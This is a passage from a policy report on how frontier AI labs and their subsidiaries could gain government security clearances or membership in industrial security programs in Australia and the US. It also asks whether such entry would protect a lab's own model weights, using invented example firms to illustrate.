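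However, the lab would not need IPSA for a handful of researchers. The policy allows a contracting authority to sponsor a contractor's employees directly, and the Ministry of Defence does this for people in preliminary discussions, before any contract exists. The AI department could probably do the same for the lab's researchers if they had a real need to see the report. Outside defence, ONR, the nuclear regulator, keeps its own list of bodies that can sponsor nuclear industry staff for vetting.

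## Membership by application in Australia and how far it works without a contract

Since 9 April 2019, companies have been able to nominate themselves for membership of Australia's Defence Industry Security Program (DISP) without a sponsor or a Defence contract. The reform also gave each company a single membership for all its work, and existing members had 24 months to reapply, according to Defence Connect's *Defence Industry Security Program to support response to security challenges*.

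Defence wanted more members as well as an end to the catch-22 for new suppliers. The Australian National Audit Office found that the main measurable goal of Defence's March 2019 communication strategy was to increase membership, and that the strategy did not present the program as a way to manage security risk.

The Australian Government (2024) told Parliament that DISP is "a membership rather than a contract based program". That is a fair description of the lowest level of membership, but it is less accurate for the three higher levels, because a firm must justify its need for them and nearly all the evidence of need that Defence lists comes from contracts.

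### Who can apply

The Australian Department of Defence's January 2026 policy lets any Australian firm apply for membership if it wants to supply Defence, directly or through another contractor. A company that only wants official help with its own security would not clearly qualify.

The formal conditions are modest. The firm must be solvent and have an Australian business or company number. A director or senior executive must serve as chief security officer and a member of staff as security officer, though one person can do both jobs. Even at the lowest level, the policy calls for Australian citizens who can obtain a Baseline clearance, the first tier of Australian vetting. The firm also needs a dedicated email account on a system hosted in Australia, which could be awkward for a subsidiary that uses its foreign parent's mail servers.

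Each applicant must declare its foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Department of Defence asks about foreign directors, shareholders, revenue, investments and agreements with foreign persons, and passes its assessment to the officials who buy from the firm. Foreign-owned companies can still be members. The National Audit Office found that Naval Group Australia and Rheinmetall Defence Australia, which belong to French and German arms makers, had both held membership since they signed large Defence contracts. Officials also look at links to sanctioned regimes or terrorist organisations, and may consider business with states whose strategic interests conflict with Australia's.

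Defence may refuse a firm that meets every condition if it has concerns that membership would not be in Defence's interest or the national interest. This gives officials wide discretion, but the applicant can respond in writing before Defence makes an adverse decision and can ask for a review afterwards. According to the Department of Defence, the applicant can then appeal to the Commonwealth Ombudsman or the courts.

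Membership is free, but firms pay for any security measures they need to add. When a firm falls short, Defence often puts it through "uplift", in which officials list the improvements it must make before joining. In June 2021, 219 of the 591 applicants waiting were at this stage. Small and medium-sized businesses can apply for grants of A$10,000 to A$100,000 towards the cost, according to the Australian Department of Defence's August 2025 brochure.

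### The cyber standard

The cyber requirement causes applicants "the most angst", according to the Australian Industry Group's *new disp cyber compliance requirements*. Until late 2024, firms had to adopt four basic measures recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The Department of Defence's *Policy Factsheet Industry* (2024) announced that firms would have to adopt the Directorate's full "Essential Eight", which includes patching software quickly, requiring a second form of identification at login and restricting administrator accounts.

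Firms had to reach the second maturity level for all eight, and the Department of Defence assessed this with a questionnaire covering 107 controls. A company with an international certification such as ISO 27001 could reuse its paperwork but still had to show how it met each of the eight. In July 2026 the department still applied this standard to every member.

Defence then moved to what it calls system-based cyber assurance. Gliddon (2026), in *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series*, reported in June that the Directorate had begun introducing a new "Essentials" series, whose first part covers ordinary business IT. By December, Defence was asking new applicants to describe the corporate system on which they expected to keep Defence information. It uses the answers to decide which checks apply, so the requirements now vary with the information, the system and the risk.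 The January 2026 policy currently does not match Defence's website. It still contains the Essential Eight requirement, with a note that Defence will revise it if the Directorate replaces the Eight.

The change probably makes little difference to which of a firm's computers Defence examines, because the older standard already covered only the corporate systems the firm used to correspond with Defence. An AI lab might meet either version by securing its office network well, even if its model weights were on machines that neither version covered.

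### How far membership is voluntary

A firm can apply without an invitation and withdraw at any time, but Defence requires membership for firms that work on classified material, handle weapons or explosive ordnance, or guard its bases. It can also make membership a condition of any contract. The main exception is for firms whose staff handle classified information only inside Defence facilities and on Defence systems. The policy also refers to membership as a condition of decisions by the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the government on foreign investment, so some foreign-owned companies may have to join.

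The level a firm can reach without a contract is the more important limit. Entry level covers information marked OFFICIAL or OFFICIAL: Sensitive, which is below the classified grades. Levels 1, 2 and 3 cover PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET respectively. A firm chooses separate levels for its personnel security, premises and networks. It must then meet the highest of those levels in a fourth domain, governance, which covers its security policies and the people responsible for them.

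Under the policy, firms without a Defence contract "should apply for Entry Level membership across all domains". Applicants for Levels 1 to 3 must justify the higher level, and the policy gives work on highly classified programs as an example. The August 2025 brochure is slightly less strict, since firms can choose a level that reflects their "current and/or likely" security obligations to Defence.

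Defence's website explains how a firm can show a business need "in the absence of a contract", but all three ways it lists involve one. A firm with a current contract can rely on a notice from its Defence contract manager. If the contract is still to come, the manager can provide a letter of endorsement. A subcontractor can get a similar letter from the company that engages it, which Defence calls the "sponsoring entity". The website does not present the list as complete, so other evidence might succeed, but the firm would be asking officials to go beyond their own guidance. Both letters also look a lot like sponsorship, because someone outside the firm vouches for its need.

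In its February 2025 factsheet, the Department of Defence warned that a contract alone would not justify a higher level. It told applicants to choose Entry for premises and networks unless they already had accreditation from Defence or needed a higher level to fulfil a current contract. The January 2026 policy has a similar rule for a firm's first application, but only for networks. A letter about a future contract could therefore help a firm obtain a higher personnel level, which would let it sponsor its own employees for clearances, but the firm would normally have to wait until the contract was in force before seeking a higher level for its premises and networks.

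A firm with no contract or prospect of one can therefore expect Entry membership in all four domains, but nothing higher. Because the policy uses the word "should", the firm can still ask for a higher personnel level, but it would have none of the evidence Defence lists.

### An AI lab's subsidiary applies

Suppose an American frontier lab owns Carrow Australia, an invented company with thirty staff in Sydney. Carrow sells access to the lab's models to banks and hospitals. It has never worked for Defence but wants to.

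Carrow applies for Entry level. Its managing director and office manager, both Australian citizens, become chief security officer and security officer respectively. The office manager fills in the online application and attaches a chart that traces Carrow's ownership up to the American lab and its ultimate beneficiaries. Carrow must also show that it screens new staff to an Australian standard, trains them to notice insider threats, and keeps registers of security incidents and overseas travel.

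Members' duty to record all contacts with foreign nationals, official and unofficial, fits Carrow badly because, read literally, it includes every call with head office. Defence has admitted subsidiaries of foreign arms makers, so it presumably has a practical way of handling this.

Officials then review Carrow's documents, interview its security staff and assess its corporate system. They also examine the American lab's control over Carrow, and the result of that check could be the hardest to predict. The policy sets no maximum foreign shareholding, so the result would depend on who had invested in the lab and how Defence viewed them.

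If the Australian Department of Defence admitted Carrow, the firm would receive a membership certificate, security training, advice and current security information. Defence would sponsor clearances for its two officers, which is more vetting than an American or British firm can get without a sponsor. But Carrow could not sponsor clearances for its other staff or hold material above OFFICIAL: Sensitive. Defence also says that membership does not guarantee contracts. In return, Carrow would have to report security incidents and changes of ownership, file an annual security report and cooperate with audits.

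A year later, Carrow asks for Level 2 because it wants to read SECRET reports on hackers who target AI companies and store the reports in its office. Its security officer would need a higher clearance, Negative Vetting 1, and could then sponsor colleagues for it. Defence would have to accredit at least one room and one network for SECRET material.

Carrow would struggle to justify an upgrade. It could truthfully argue that foreign spies probably want the lab's models and that the reports would help it defend them, but that is the company's own need, which Defence's guidance does not give as a reason for a higher level. Under the policy, officials will not consider an upgrade request that lacks an appropriate justification, so Carrow would most likely stay at Entry.

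If a Defence team wanted Carrow to test a model on SECRET data, a letter from the team's contract manager could support an application for the higher personnel level. Once Carrow had signed a contract requiring it to do the work at its own office, it could also seek Level 2 for the room and the network. A research partnership might serve instead of a contract, because the policy requires contract managers to notify the program when Defence engages a firm "via contract, panel, or partnership". But the website's list does not mention partnerships.

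### Waiting times and the queue

In its February 2025 factsheet, Defence expected processing to take 2–3 months for Entry and 4–6 months for the higher levels. These estimates assume that the firm already has all the clearances and accreditations it needs. The August brochure gave a general range of 90 to 180 days. Carrow's officers would start with no clearances, and Defence will not grant membership until both have them, so Carrow should expect to wait longer. For Level 2, it would also need time to build a secure room and get it accredited.

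Defence gave firms the same estimates in 2021 and mostly missed them. According to the National Audit Office's figures, only 15 of the 142 Entry memberships granted between April 2019 and June 2021 took less than three months. At Level 2, 45 of 154 took six months or less. Those years included the worst of the backlog, and some applicants probably lacked clearances when they applied, so the figures are a poor guide to current waiting times.

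Carrow would probably be near the back of the queue. Defence gives priority to firms that hold, or are bidding or negotiating for, a Defence contract or a place on a supplier panel, and to firms in the shipbuilding supply chain. It began ranking applicants in January 2021, using four groups. The auditors recorded how many firms in each group had become members by 18 January:

| Applicant's position | Applications | Memberships granted |
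|---|---|---|
| Contract supporting a current military operation | 428 | 165 |
| Any other Defence contract | 266 | 19 |
| Planning to tender, or negotiating | 113 | 14 |
| No relationship with Defence and no immediate tender | 285 | 21 |

Only 7% of the firms with no relationship to Defence had become members, but the share was the same for firms with ordinary contracts. Defence told the auditors that it had no effective system of priorities before January 2021, so the ranking can't explain these results. The table is better evidence of demand, because more than a third of the applications came from the last two groups, whose firms generally could not have applied under the old rule.

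### Why the American parent cannot join

Only Carrow would hold the membership. The policy limits membership to businesses that are registered as Australian and located in Australia, and Defence states that an overseas entity cannot be a member.

Defence does not give a reason on its website, but the program's design suggests that Defence could not easily check a headquarters in San Francisco. Its checks rely on Australia's own vetting agency, on security officers who are Australian citizens and on audits that can include site visits. Defence relies on a foreign company's own government instead. Such a company can work on Australian classified contracts if its country has a security-of-information agreement with Australia and the two governments recognise its facility clearance.

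This would not help an American lab that has no government work, because the clearance Australia would recognise is the American one, which the lab can't get without a sponsor. Carrow's membership would not make the parent a member or give it an American clearance.

### What the audit found

The National Audit Office published its audit of DISP in 2021. The auditors read Defence's policies and records, spoke to officials and companies, and analysed application data. They also planned to check, in a statistically valid sample of contracts that required membership, whether each contractor held it at the right level. Defence could not produce a complete list of those contracts, so the auditors dropped the plan.

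The auditors looked instead at four large contracts they knew from other audits, all of which required membership. Naval Group and Rheinmetall had been members since signing their contracts. Luerssen Australia became a member nearly three and a half years after signing its contract for patrol vessels. Austal Ships had been a member under the old rules and was still waiting for its new membership.

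The auditors did not assess how well Defence vets applicants or re-examine its decisions to admit them. The audit is therefore good evidence about how Defence supervised its members and contracts, but it can't show whether open entry let in firms that Defence should have refused.

The auditors found that Defence supervised members poorly. It had completed detailed reviews of four of its more than 650 members. The reviews did not test the firms' security controls, and only one of the four firms agreed to address everything Defence had identified. In June 2021, 27% of the annual security reports due from newer members were overdue. The auditors found no evidence that Defence had analysed the reports it received, though Defence said it used them to plan its audits. Members reported 294 security incidents between January and November 2020. Defence rated 172 as major and investigated one, which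 it said was the only incident that met its threshold for investigation.

A 2019 internal review had already found contractors handling classified information without valid membership. Defence recorded nine major security incidents as a result, but the auditors found that it had pursued no contractual, criminal or financial penalties. They judged Defence's administration of the contractual requirements "partially effective".

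### Defence's response and later figures

Defence agreed to all six of the auditors' recommendations and pointed to the progress it had already made. It granted 445 memberships between January and June 2021, compared with 212 in the previous 21 months, largely because it had hired many more people. Spending on the program rose from A$1.2 million in 2019–20 to A$10 million in 2020–21, and 58 of the 70 staff in the second year were contractors.

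The program kept growing for a while, but open entry has attracted far fewer members than Defence once expected. In 2020, officials were planning for an estimated 5,000. The Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP* gives a budget of A$22.6 million for 2021–22 and a membership of 1,268 in December 2022. By August 2025, the program had just over 1,400 members, and Defence expected it to reach 2,000 that year. The membership figures are net, so they don't show how many firms joined and then left.

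Parliament remained dissatisfied with the supervision of members. In a statement carried by Medianet (2023), Julian Hill, who chaired the Defence subcommittee, said the audit had raised "serious concerns" about how Defence managed non-compliance. His committee asked Defence to show, using a reliable sample of contracts, that those requiring membership included the necessary clause. The auditors had wanted something similar two years earlier.

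Defence still couldn't provide the sample in December 2024. The Australian Government explained in its update that Defence did not specifically look for missing DISP clauses in its procurement audits and still needed a central store of contract data. Defence had used published contract categories to identify about 4,000 contracts that required membership and about 5,000 more that might. Nobody had checked the contracts, so the second figure may be much too high.

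The committee also asked how many contracts had triggered action for non-compliance. Defence answered that companies, not contracts, usually triggered it, and described a pilot that would take "a number of entities" through the process in 2025. It has since launched a Return to Compliance Program for members with continuing problems.

None of these figures separates firms that joined without a contract from the rest, so we can't tell whether those firms have worse security. They do appear to get less scrutiny. Before admitting an Entry member, officials review its documents, interview its security staff by telephone and assess its answers about its computer systems. After that, the firm reports on its own compliance once a year. Defence chooses members for desktop audits and site visits according to risk, and a firm with no Defence work and no classified material is unlikely to rank as high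 risk.

Defence can enforce security clauses against a contractor, but it can do little more to a member with no contract than restrict or end its membership. If its membership ended, a company like Carrow would lose its training, its security information and its two officers' clearances, but no revenue. The risk to the government is small because the firm holds no classified material. For the same reason, its certificate is weak evidence that it could keep a capable spy out of its systems.

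## Access to government secrets without a classified contract

Most American firms that see government secrets do so because the government is buying something from them. The Navy shows Larkfield Acoustics its submarine recordings so that Larkfield can analyse them, and the access ends with the work. But an agency may also have reasons to share secrets with a firm that sells it nothing. For example, it may want to warn a power company that foreign hackers have found a way into its control systems, or to test a firm's product, which may require showing the firm's staff part of a classified test or its results.

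An agency that only wants to inform or test a firm has no purchase contract to cancel if the firm is careless with secrets. Being informed or tested is still the more likely route to access for a frontier AI lab with no government contract, because US agencies already test labs' models and have orders to help protect them.

### The program for critical infrastructure

Under the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program (CCIPP), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shares classified cyber security information with certain employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. The program comes from Executive Order 13691, which President Obama signed in February 2015 to promote sharing cyber security information with the private sector. The order amended the 1993 order behind the industrial security program, and part 2004 of the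 Code of Federal Regulations now covers both.

An executive authorized to commit the company signs a security agreement with DHS. The company also names a security point of contact, who must be eligible to see classified information and who keeps DHS informed about the company and its cleared employees. Under section 117.22, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 32.117.22 DHS CCIPP*, DHS decides which employees get personal clearances. DHS also takes on duties similar to those of a facility security officer, a post that ordinary contractors must fill themselves.

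The program is only for companies that don't need to store classified information, have no other agreement that requires access to it, and have no existing clearance. A bank's security chief could read a Secret report on a hacking group, presumably in a government building, but could not take a copy back to the bank.

The regulations do not expressly exempt the CCIPP from the rule that a company needs a sponsor, but they let DHS set its own procedures for deciding which companies are eligible, as long as these are consistent with the wider program. A provision on foreign-influenced companies allows DHS to "sponsor" them as part of the CCIPP, which suggests that DHS acts as the sponsor for every member. A company therefore needs no contract, and no acquisition office or cleared contractor has to vouch for it. But it can join only if DHS wants to share information with it.

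If a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), DHS must also propose measures to reduce the risk and get the other four agencies that oversee industrial security to agree that the measures are sufficient. If one of them objects, the Secretary of Homeland Security can take the dispute to the president's national security adviser. DHS may share with the company only information that the government could release to the foreign country involved, and nothing classified under nuclear law. A lab with large foreign investors could therefore join and still not receive the reports it most wanted.

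The CCIPP rules were still in force in June 2026, so DHS has the legal authority to run the program, but it is unclear whether DHS is admitting companies.

### Whether a frontier lab could qualify

Part 2004 defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the United States that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The rule refers to a 2013 presidential directive for the list of covered sectors, which include information technology.

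Suppose the American parent of Carrow Australia is a frontier lab called Halden, which sells only to businesses and the public. If hospitals and banks depend on Halden's models, the company could argue that destroying its data centres would harm the country. The argument gets stronger as more of the economy runs on AI.

However, the definition depends on what would happen if someone incapacitated or destroyed the asset, and theft does neither. If a foreign intelligence service copied Halden's weights, Halden's own systems would keep running. The lab would have to qualify on the grounds that its customers rely on it, even though it wanted the information mainly to prevent theft.

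Recent federal policy tends to treat AI companies and critical infrastructure as different groups. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in collaboration with "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". Its examples of these operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is only weak evidence against Halden, because the order defines neither group and a company could belong to both.

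Many of the best-known AI companies would fail a different condition, because they already do classified work. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others had signed agreements letting the Pentagon use their models in classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was already in use in classified systems before theirs. Such agreements often give a company's staff access to secrets, though not automatically. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI described cleared employees working alongside government personnel. These companies can get access through the ordinary program, so the CCIPP would matter mostly to a lab like Halden.

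### Testing agreements and the 2026 framework

The government also tests models that it isn't buying. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has agreements with developers that give officials early access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic made these agreements under the Biden administration, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI looks for cybersecurity, misuse and national security risks, but it does not block releases. Sensitive material mostly goes from the lab to the government, so a lab can take part without seeing government secrets.

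Executive Order 14409 added a second channel and gave a leading role in it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold.

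The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can also help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for government access, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would take part, and Anthropic welcomed the order.

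The order does not address clearances for companies or their employees. It requires protections for confidentiality and against insider risk when the government has access to a model, but these seem intended to protect the developer's property while officials examine it. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify how they would share a classified result with people without clearances. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold.

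Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. The White House had not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown. The public knows its contents only from what sources told journalists.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who had access and limits on employees' use. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took this to mean that the lab's own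 staff would lose some access to their model for up to 30 days. Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The published accounts don't mention clearances for lab staff. They also differ on how firm the companies' commitments are. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both could be true if the companies accepted the terms informally.

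### Testing as a ground for sponsorship

A CAISI agreement would count as an "agreement" under part 2004, because the definition includes almost any arrangement between an agency and a firm. A lab's arrangement with the government under the August framework would also count once the two had agreed on terms. The CCIPP rules support this reading, because they limit that program to companies with no "other" agreement requiring access. The word "other" implies that the DHS security agreement is itself an agreement, even though DHS buys nothing under it.

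The regulations also require the firm to need classified information for a legitimate government requirement. Checking whether a model could help someone attack American networks is clearly a government purpose, but the lab's need for access depends on what its staff must see. Halden has no such need if the NSA tests its model and tells the company only that the model is above the threshold. But if the NSA wants Halden's engineers to study which classified attacks the model completed, so that they can train it to refuse, they do need access, and the agreement could support sponsorship.

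That conclusion is an inference, since neither regulation mentions AI testing and DCSA's guidance refers to classified contracts. An agency would also have to act as sponsor. The NSA could do this more easily than CAISI because it belongs to the Defense Department, which has many contracting offices and runs the clearance process. CAISI is part of Commerce and would face the same obstacles as the Commerce team that wanted to show Larkfield a report.

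Time could be a bigger problem than the legal wording. The review lasts at most 30 days, so a clearance process that began at the same time would finish long after the review ended. Halden would need a standing agreement that justified access before it submitted a model, and the agency would have to explain why Halden still needed access between tests.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same week, may provide a better basis. It directed the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises that simulate attacks, help with vetting staff and better security for data centres. The memorandum doesn't require a company to sell anything to the government in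 return.

Its published text does not mention clearances or change the rules on access, so Halden's staff would still need clearances to read classified threat reports. But a partnership is an agreement, and helping to secure advanced AI would now be the government's stated aim. This distinguishes Halden from Larkfield, which could not get a clearance just because it wanted to read about the hackers attacking it. The Defense Department, the Department of Energy or the Director of National Intelligence could probably both sponsor Halden and decide on its eligibility, because part 2004 lets an agency that oversees industrial security do the work of a contracting activity itself.

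The agencies had until early October 2026 to develop the partnerships, and it is unclear whether they have formed any. They do not have to include any particular lab.

The memorandum also treats informing and testing a company separately from buying its products. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including one that no vendor should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include testing and sharing threat intelligence. Officials evidently expected that they might still want to warn or test a company they no longer wanted as an ordinary supplier.

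### Proposals to clear or vet lab staff

Labs had asked for easier access before the memorandum. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), cites March 2025 proposals from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's recommendations to the White House called for faster security clearances for AI professionals and regular collaboration between frontier labs and intelligence agencies.

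The RAND researchers suggest that the government could get intelligence to the labs by giving selected employees security clearances or by writing "tearlines", declassified summaries that give the warning but leave out how the government learned of it. In their example, intelligence officers write a tearline about a phishing campaign against AI labs and send it through a single lead agency. The labs search their systems for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The agency removes the labs' names and passes the findings to the intelligence officers, who then give more detail to the labs that were hit.

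Clearances allow deeper discussion, but the researchers caution that cleared employees can't freely share what they learn with colleagues. They also need access to a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secured room for handling certain intelligence. Google already works with classified data, but newer labs may not have a SCIF.

Suppose Halden's security chief reads in a SCIF that foreign spies are exploiting a flaw in the software its engineers use to log in remotely. She can't tell uncleared engineers about it. She might order them to replace the software without giving a reason, but even that could be a problem if it alerted the spies. A tearline naming the software would be less informative than the classified report but much easier to act on.

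The RAND researchers also propose that the government help labs vet their own employees, which serves a different purpose. A clearance lets someone see the government's secrets, whereas vetting of this kind would help a lab decide whom to trust with its own. They describe three possible forms:

| Form of vetting | What the government would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Investigate researchers in sensitive roles and monitor them afterwards | Only US citizens qualify |
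| Background check without a clearance | Look for risks such as links to foreign intelligence, and share the findings with the lab | DCSA would need new legal authority |
| Database screening | Check names the lab submits and return a pass or fail | Records may be incomplete or out of date |

The first option would give security clearances to people whose work is of national interest but not tied to a federal contract. It fits poorly with the current rules because part 2004 requires that employees need classified information for their assigned duties. A researcher who handles Halden's weights may be an obvious target for spies but not need classified information for her work. The government would have to find a classified task for her or change the rule.

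Screening has precedents outside classified work. The United States checks port workers before giving them access to secure areas, and it used to check staff at high-risk chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist. The chemical program found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access, according to the RAND report. That is some evidence that screening can catch people an employer would miss. But the researchers warn that checks can wrongly flag innocent people and may not detect an employee who is careless or wants money. DCSA had a substantial backlog of investigations in 2025.

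Citizenship could be the hardest constraint for AI labs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The share without US citizenship must be lower, but a system limited to citizens would still exclude many of the people with access to the most sensitive work.

The article proposes stricter checks for employees with more access. Most staff would need only basic screening, while the few who could move raw weights would face continuous vetting. It also argues that government help could ease a problem with state law. In California, an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report must tell the candidate about the inquiry and offer a copy, which is awkward if the report concerns possible espionage. Under the proposal, the government would keep the sensitive file and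 give the lab only a recommendation. This would be more discreet, but it would also make it harder for a wrongly flagged employee to contest the result.

### Secrets without secure sites

These routes could give a lab access to government secrets without making its own sites more secure. This is clearest with the CCIPP, whose members can't store classified material, so DHS has no reason to approve their rooms, safes or networks for it. Halden's security chief could read Secret reports every month while the lab's data centre remained as easy to break into as before. The government would also be taking the risk that the chief leaks its secrets.

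This correctly describes what the rules require, but a lab can use threat information to defend itself. Mitch and colleagues argue that an assessment of which states are targeting frontier models could help executives decide how much to spend on security and where. Reports on those states' methods could help the security team design its defences, and technical signs of an intrusion could help it detect one early. Labs also appear willing to pay for related expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Former officers know how spies work, but they can't pass on what remains classified, and their knowledge of current operations goes out of date.

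The evidence that government information improves security is mixed. RAND's interviewees complained that it was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. One industry expert wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often find themselves, and more of the broad assessments that executives need. In a 2019 survey that the report cites, at most 18% of practitioners who used threat intelligence named a government program as their main source. Too many warnings can also make the useful ones hard to find. The reply is therefore strongest when the information is specific, the lab could not get it elsewhere, and the lab has the staff and money to act on it.

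Government red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses, could help a lab without giving it secrets. Some use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. Halden would get a list of weaknesses to fix, and the government would not have to reveal how it knew spies might exploit them. One team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months testing a federal agency, much longer than a typical commercial test. But CISA lost red-team staff in 2025, and the RAND researchers expect some labs to hesitate to let government testers near their intellectual property. They suggest starting with exercises in which the testers work openly alongside the lab's defenders.

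## Whether entry would protect a lab's own model weights

A firm that stores Secret files must meet government standards for its rooms, networks and staff, so clearing the frontier labs can look like a way to protect their model weights too. The argument has three steps:

1. The lab enters an industrial security program.
2. Entry obliges the lab to adopt strong security controls.
3. Those controls apply to its model weights.

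Entering an industrial security program is hard for a lab with no government contract, but several of the largest AI companies already do classified work. The claim that these programs require strong controls is partly true, since it holds for a firm that keeps classified material on its own premises.

The argument that entry would protect a lab's weights fails mainly because industrial security programs protect the government's information, and the weights normally belong to the lab.

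### What the US program protects

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), the US program protects classified information "disclosed to, or developed by" contractors. A lab's own weights could count as information developed by a contractor, but the program would protect them only if they were also classified. The manual relies on an executive order and the Atomic Energy Act to define what is classified.

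The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods.
- The official expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

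A frontier model could meet three of these fairly easily. Many officials have the authority, the categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official could plausibly describe the damage if a hostile state obtained a model very good at breaking into computers.

The condition about ownership and control is the obstacle. Halden, the invented lab that sells only to businesses and the public, paid for its own training runs and made its model for its own customers. The government didn't commission the weights and doesn't own or control them. The order repeats this condition in its definition of "information", so on a strict reading Halden's weights don't count as information under the order.

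"Control" is the least certain word, because the order does not define it. An earlier order, from 1995, defined it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access. Under that definition, Halden could lend the government a copy of its weights for testing without giving it control, because no agency originated the weights and Halden would still decide who else could use them. Officials might now try a broader reading, but they are supposed to leave information unclassified when they significantly doubt the need to classify it, and they may not classify anything to restrain competition.

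A contractor can ask for its own work to be classified. If its staff produce something they believe needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Halden, once cleared, might do this if its model produced a way to break a military cipher. The agency would still have to apply the four conditions.

Some weights would meet the conditions for classification. If the Navy paid Halden to build a sonar model, Halden would be producing the weights for the government. Halden might instead train a copy of its general model further on Secret submarine recordings. Under the White House order, derivative classification includes generating classified information "in new form", and weights that retained information from the recordings might well count. The Navy would probably treat the new copy as Secret, at least until someone showed that nobody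 could recover the recordings from it. The original weights would remain unclassified.

US agencies also require protection for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. Halden's weights fall outside this category too, because the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes information that a firm keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or was created or held on the government's behalf.

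### Nuclear Restricted Data

Restricted Data is an exception, which the 2009 order leaves to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines it by subject, as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition has no ownership requirement. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first.

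Courts have not settled how far this binds private citizens. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had no clearance and said he worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

Suppose Halden's testers find that a new model can produce a workable design for part of a thermonuclear weapon. The written design might well be Restricted Data, but it is much harder to say whether the model's weights are. Nobody could point to the numbers that contain the design, yet anyone with the file could extract it by asking the model the right questions. If officials decided that the weights were Restricted Data, Halden would have to protect the whole file under nuclear secrecy rules and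 could hardly keep selling access to the model. Officials might prefer to have Halden remove the knowledge and keep the model in ordinary use.

Either way, the exception depends on what information about nuclear weapons and materials a model contains. A model could contain no Restricted Data and still be extremely dangerous if hackers used it, so nuclear law is a poor basis for protecting frontier weights in general.

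### What the British and Australian programs protect

A British clearance covers a site, but the supplier's special obligations apply to the classified parts of the work, which the Ministry of Defence lists in its security aspects letter. The ministry could list a model's weights there if it had commissioned the model or had a lab train it on Secret data. It would not normally list weights that the lab had developed for its own business.

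A lab's own model weights might still benefit from the security of a cleared site, since a fence or an alarm protects whatever is behind it. This would help only if the lab kept its weights there. If they were in a commercial data centre in another town, the ministry's adviser would have no reason to visit that data centre.

Australia's cyber requirement likewise applies only to systems that hold Defence's information. For Carrow Australia, Halden's subsidiary in Sydney, it would cover office email and file storage but not a separate training cluster that held no Defence information. Carrow might not hold any weights anyway, because Halden could keep them all in the United States.

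A lab's email system and the cluster that holds its weights may not be fully separate. If engineers use the same laptops and accounts to read email and to log in to the cluster, faster patching and a second form of identification would block some of the easier routes to the weights. A capable intelligence service would have other options, such as bribing an engineer or attacking the cluster's own software.

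### A cleared lab with an ordinary cluster

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) sponsors Halden so that its engineers can study Secret test results at Halden's office. Halden becomes eligible for access and gets clearances for six engineers. It builds a room and a network that officials approve for Secret material. Its weights stay on a cluster in a commercial data centre two states away, where 300 employees can run the model and 20 can copy it.

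| Control | Room and network for the Secret results | Cluster that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Cleared staff with a need to know | Anyone Halden allows |
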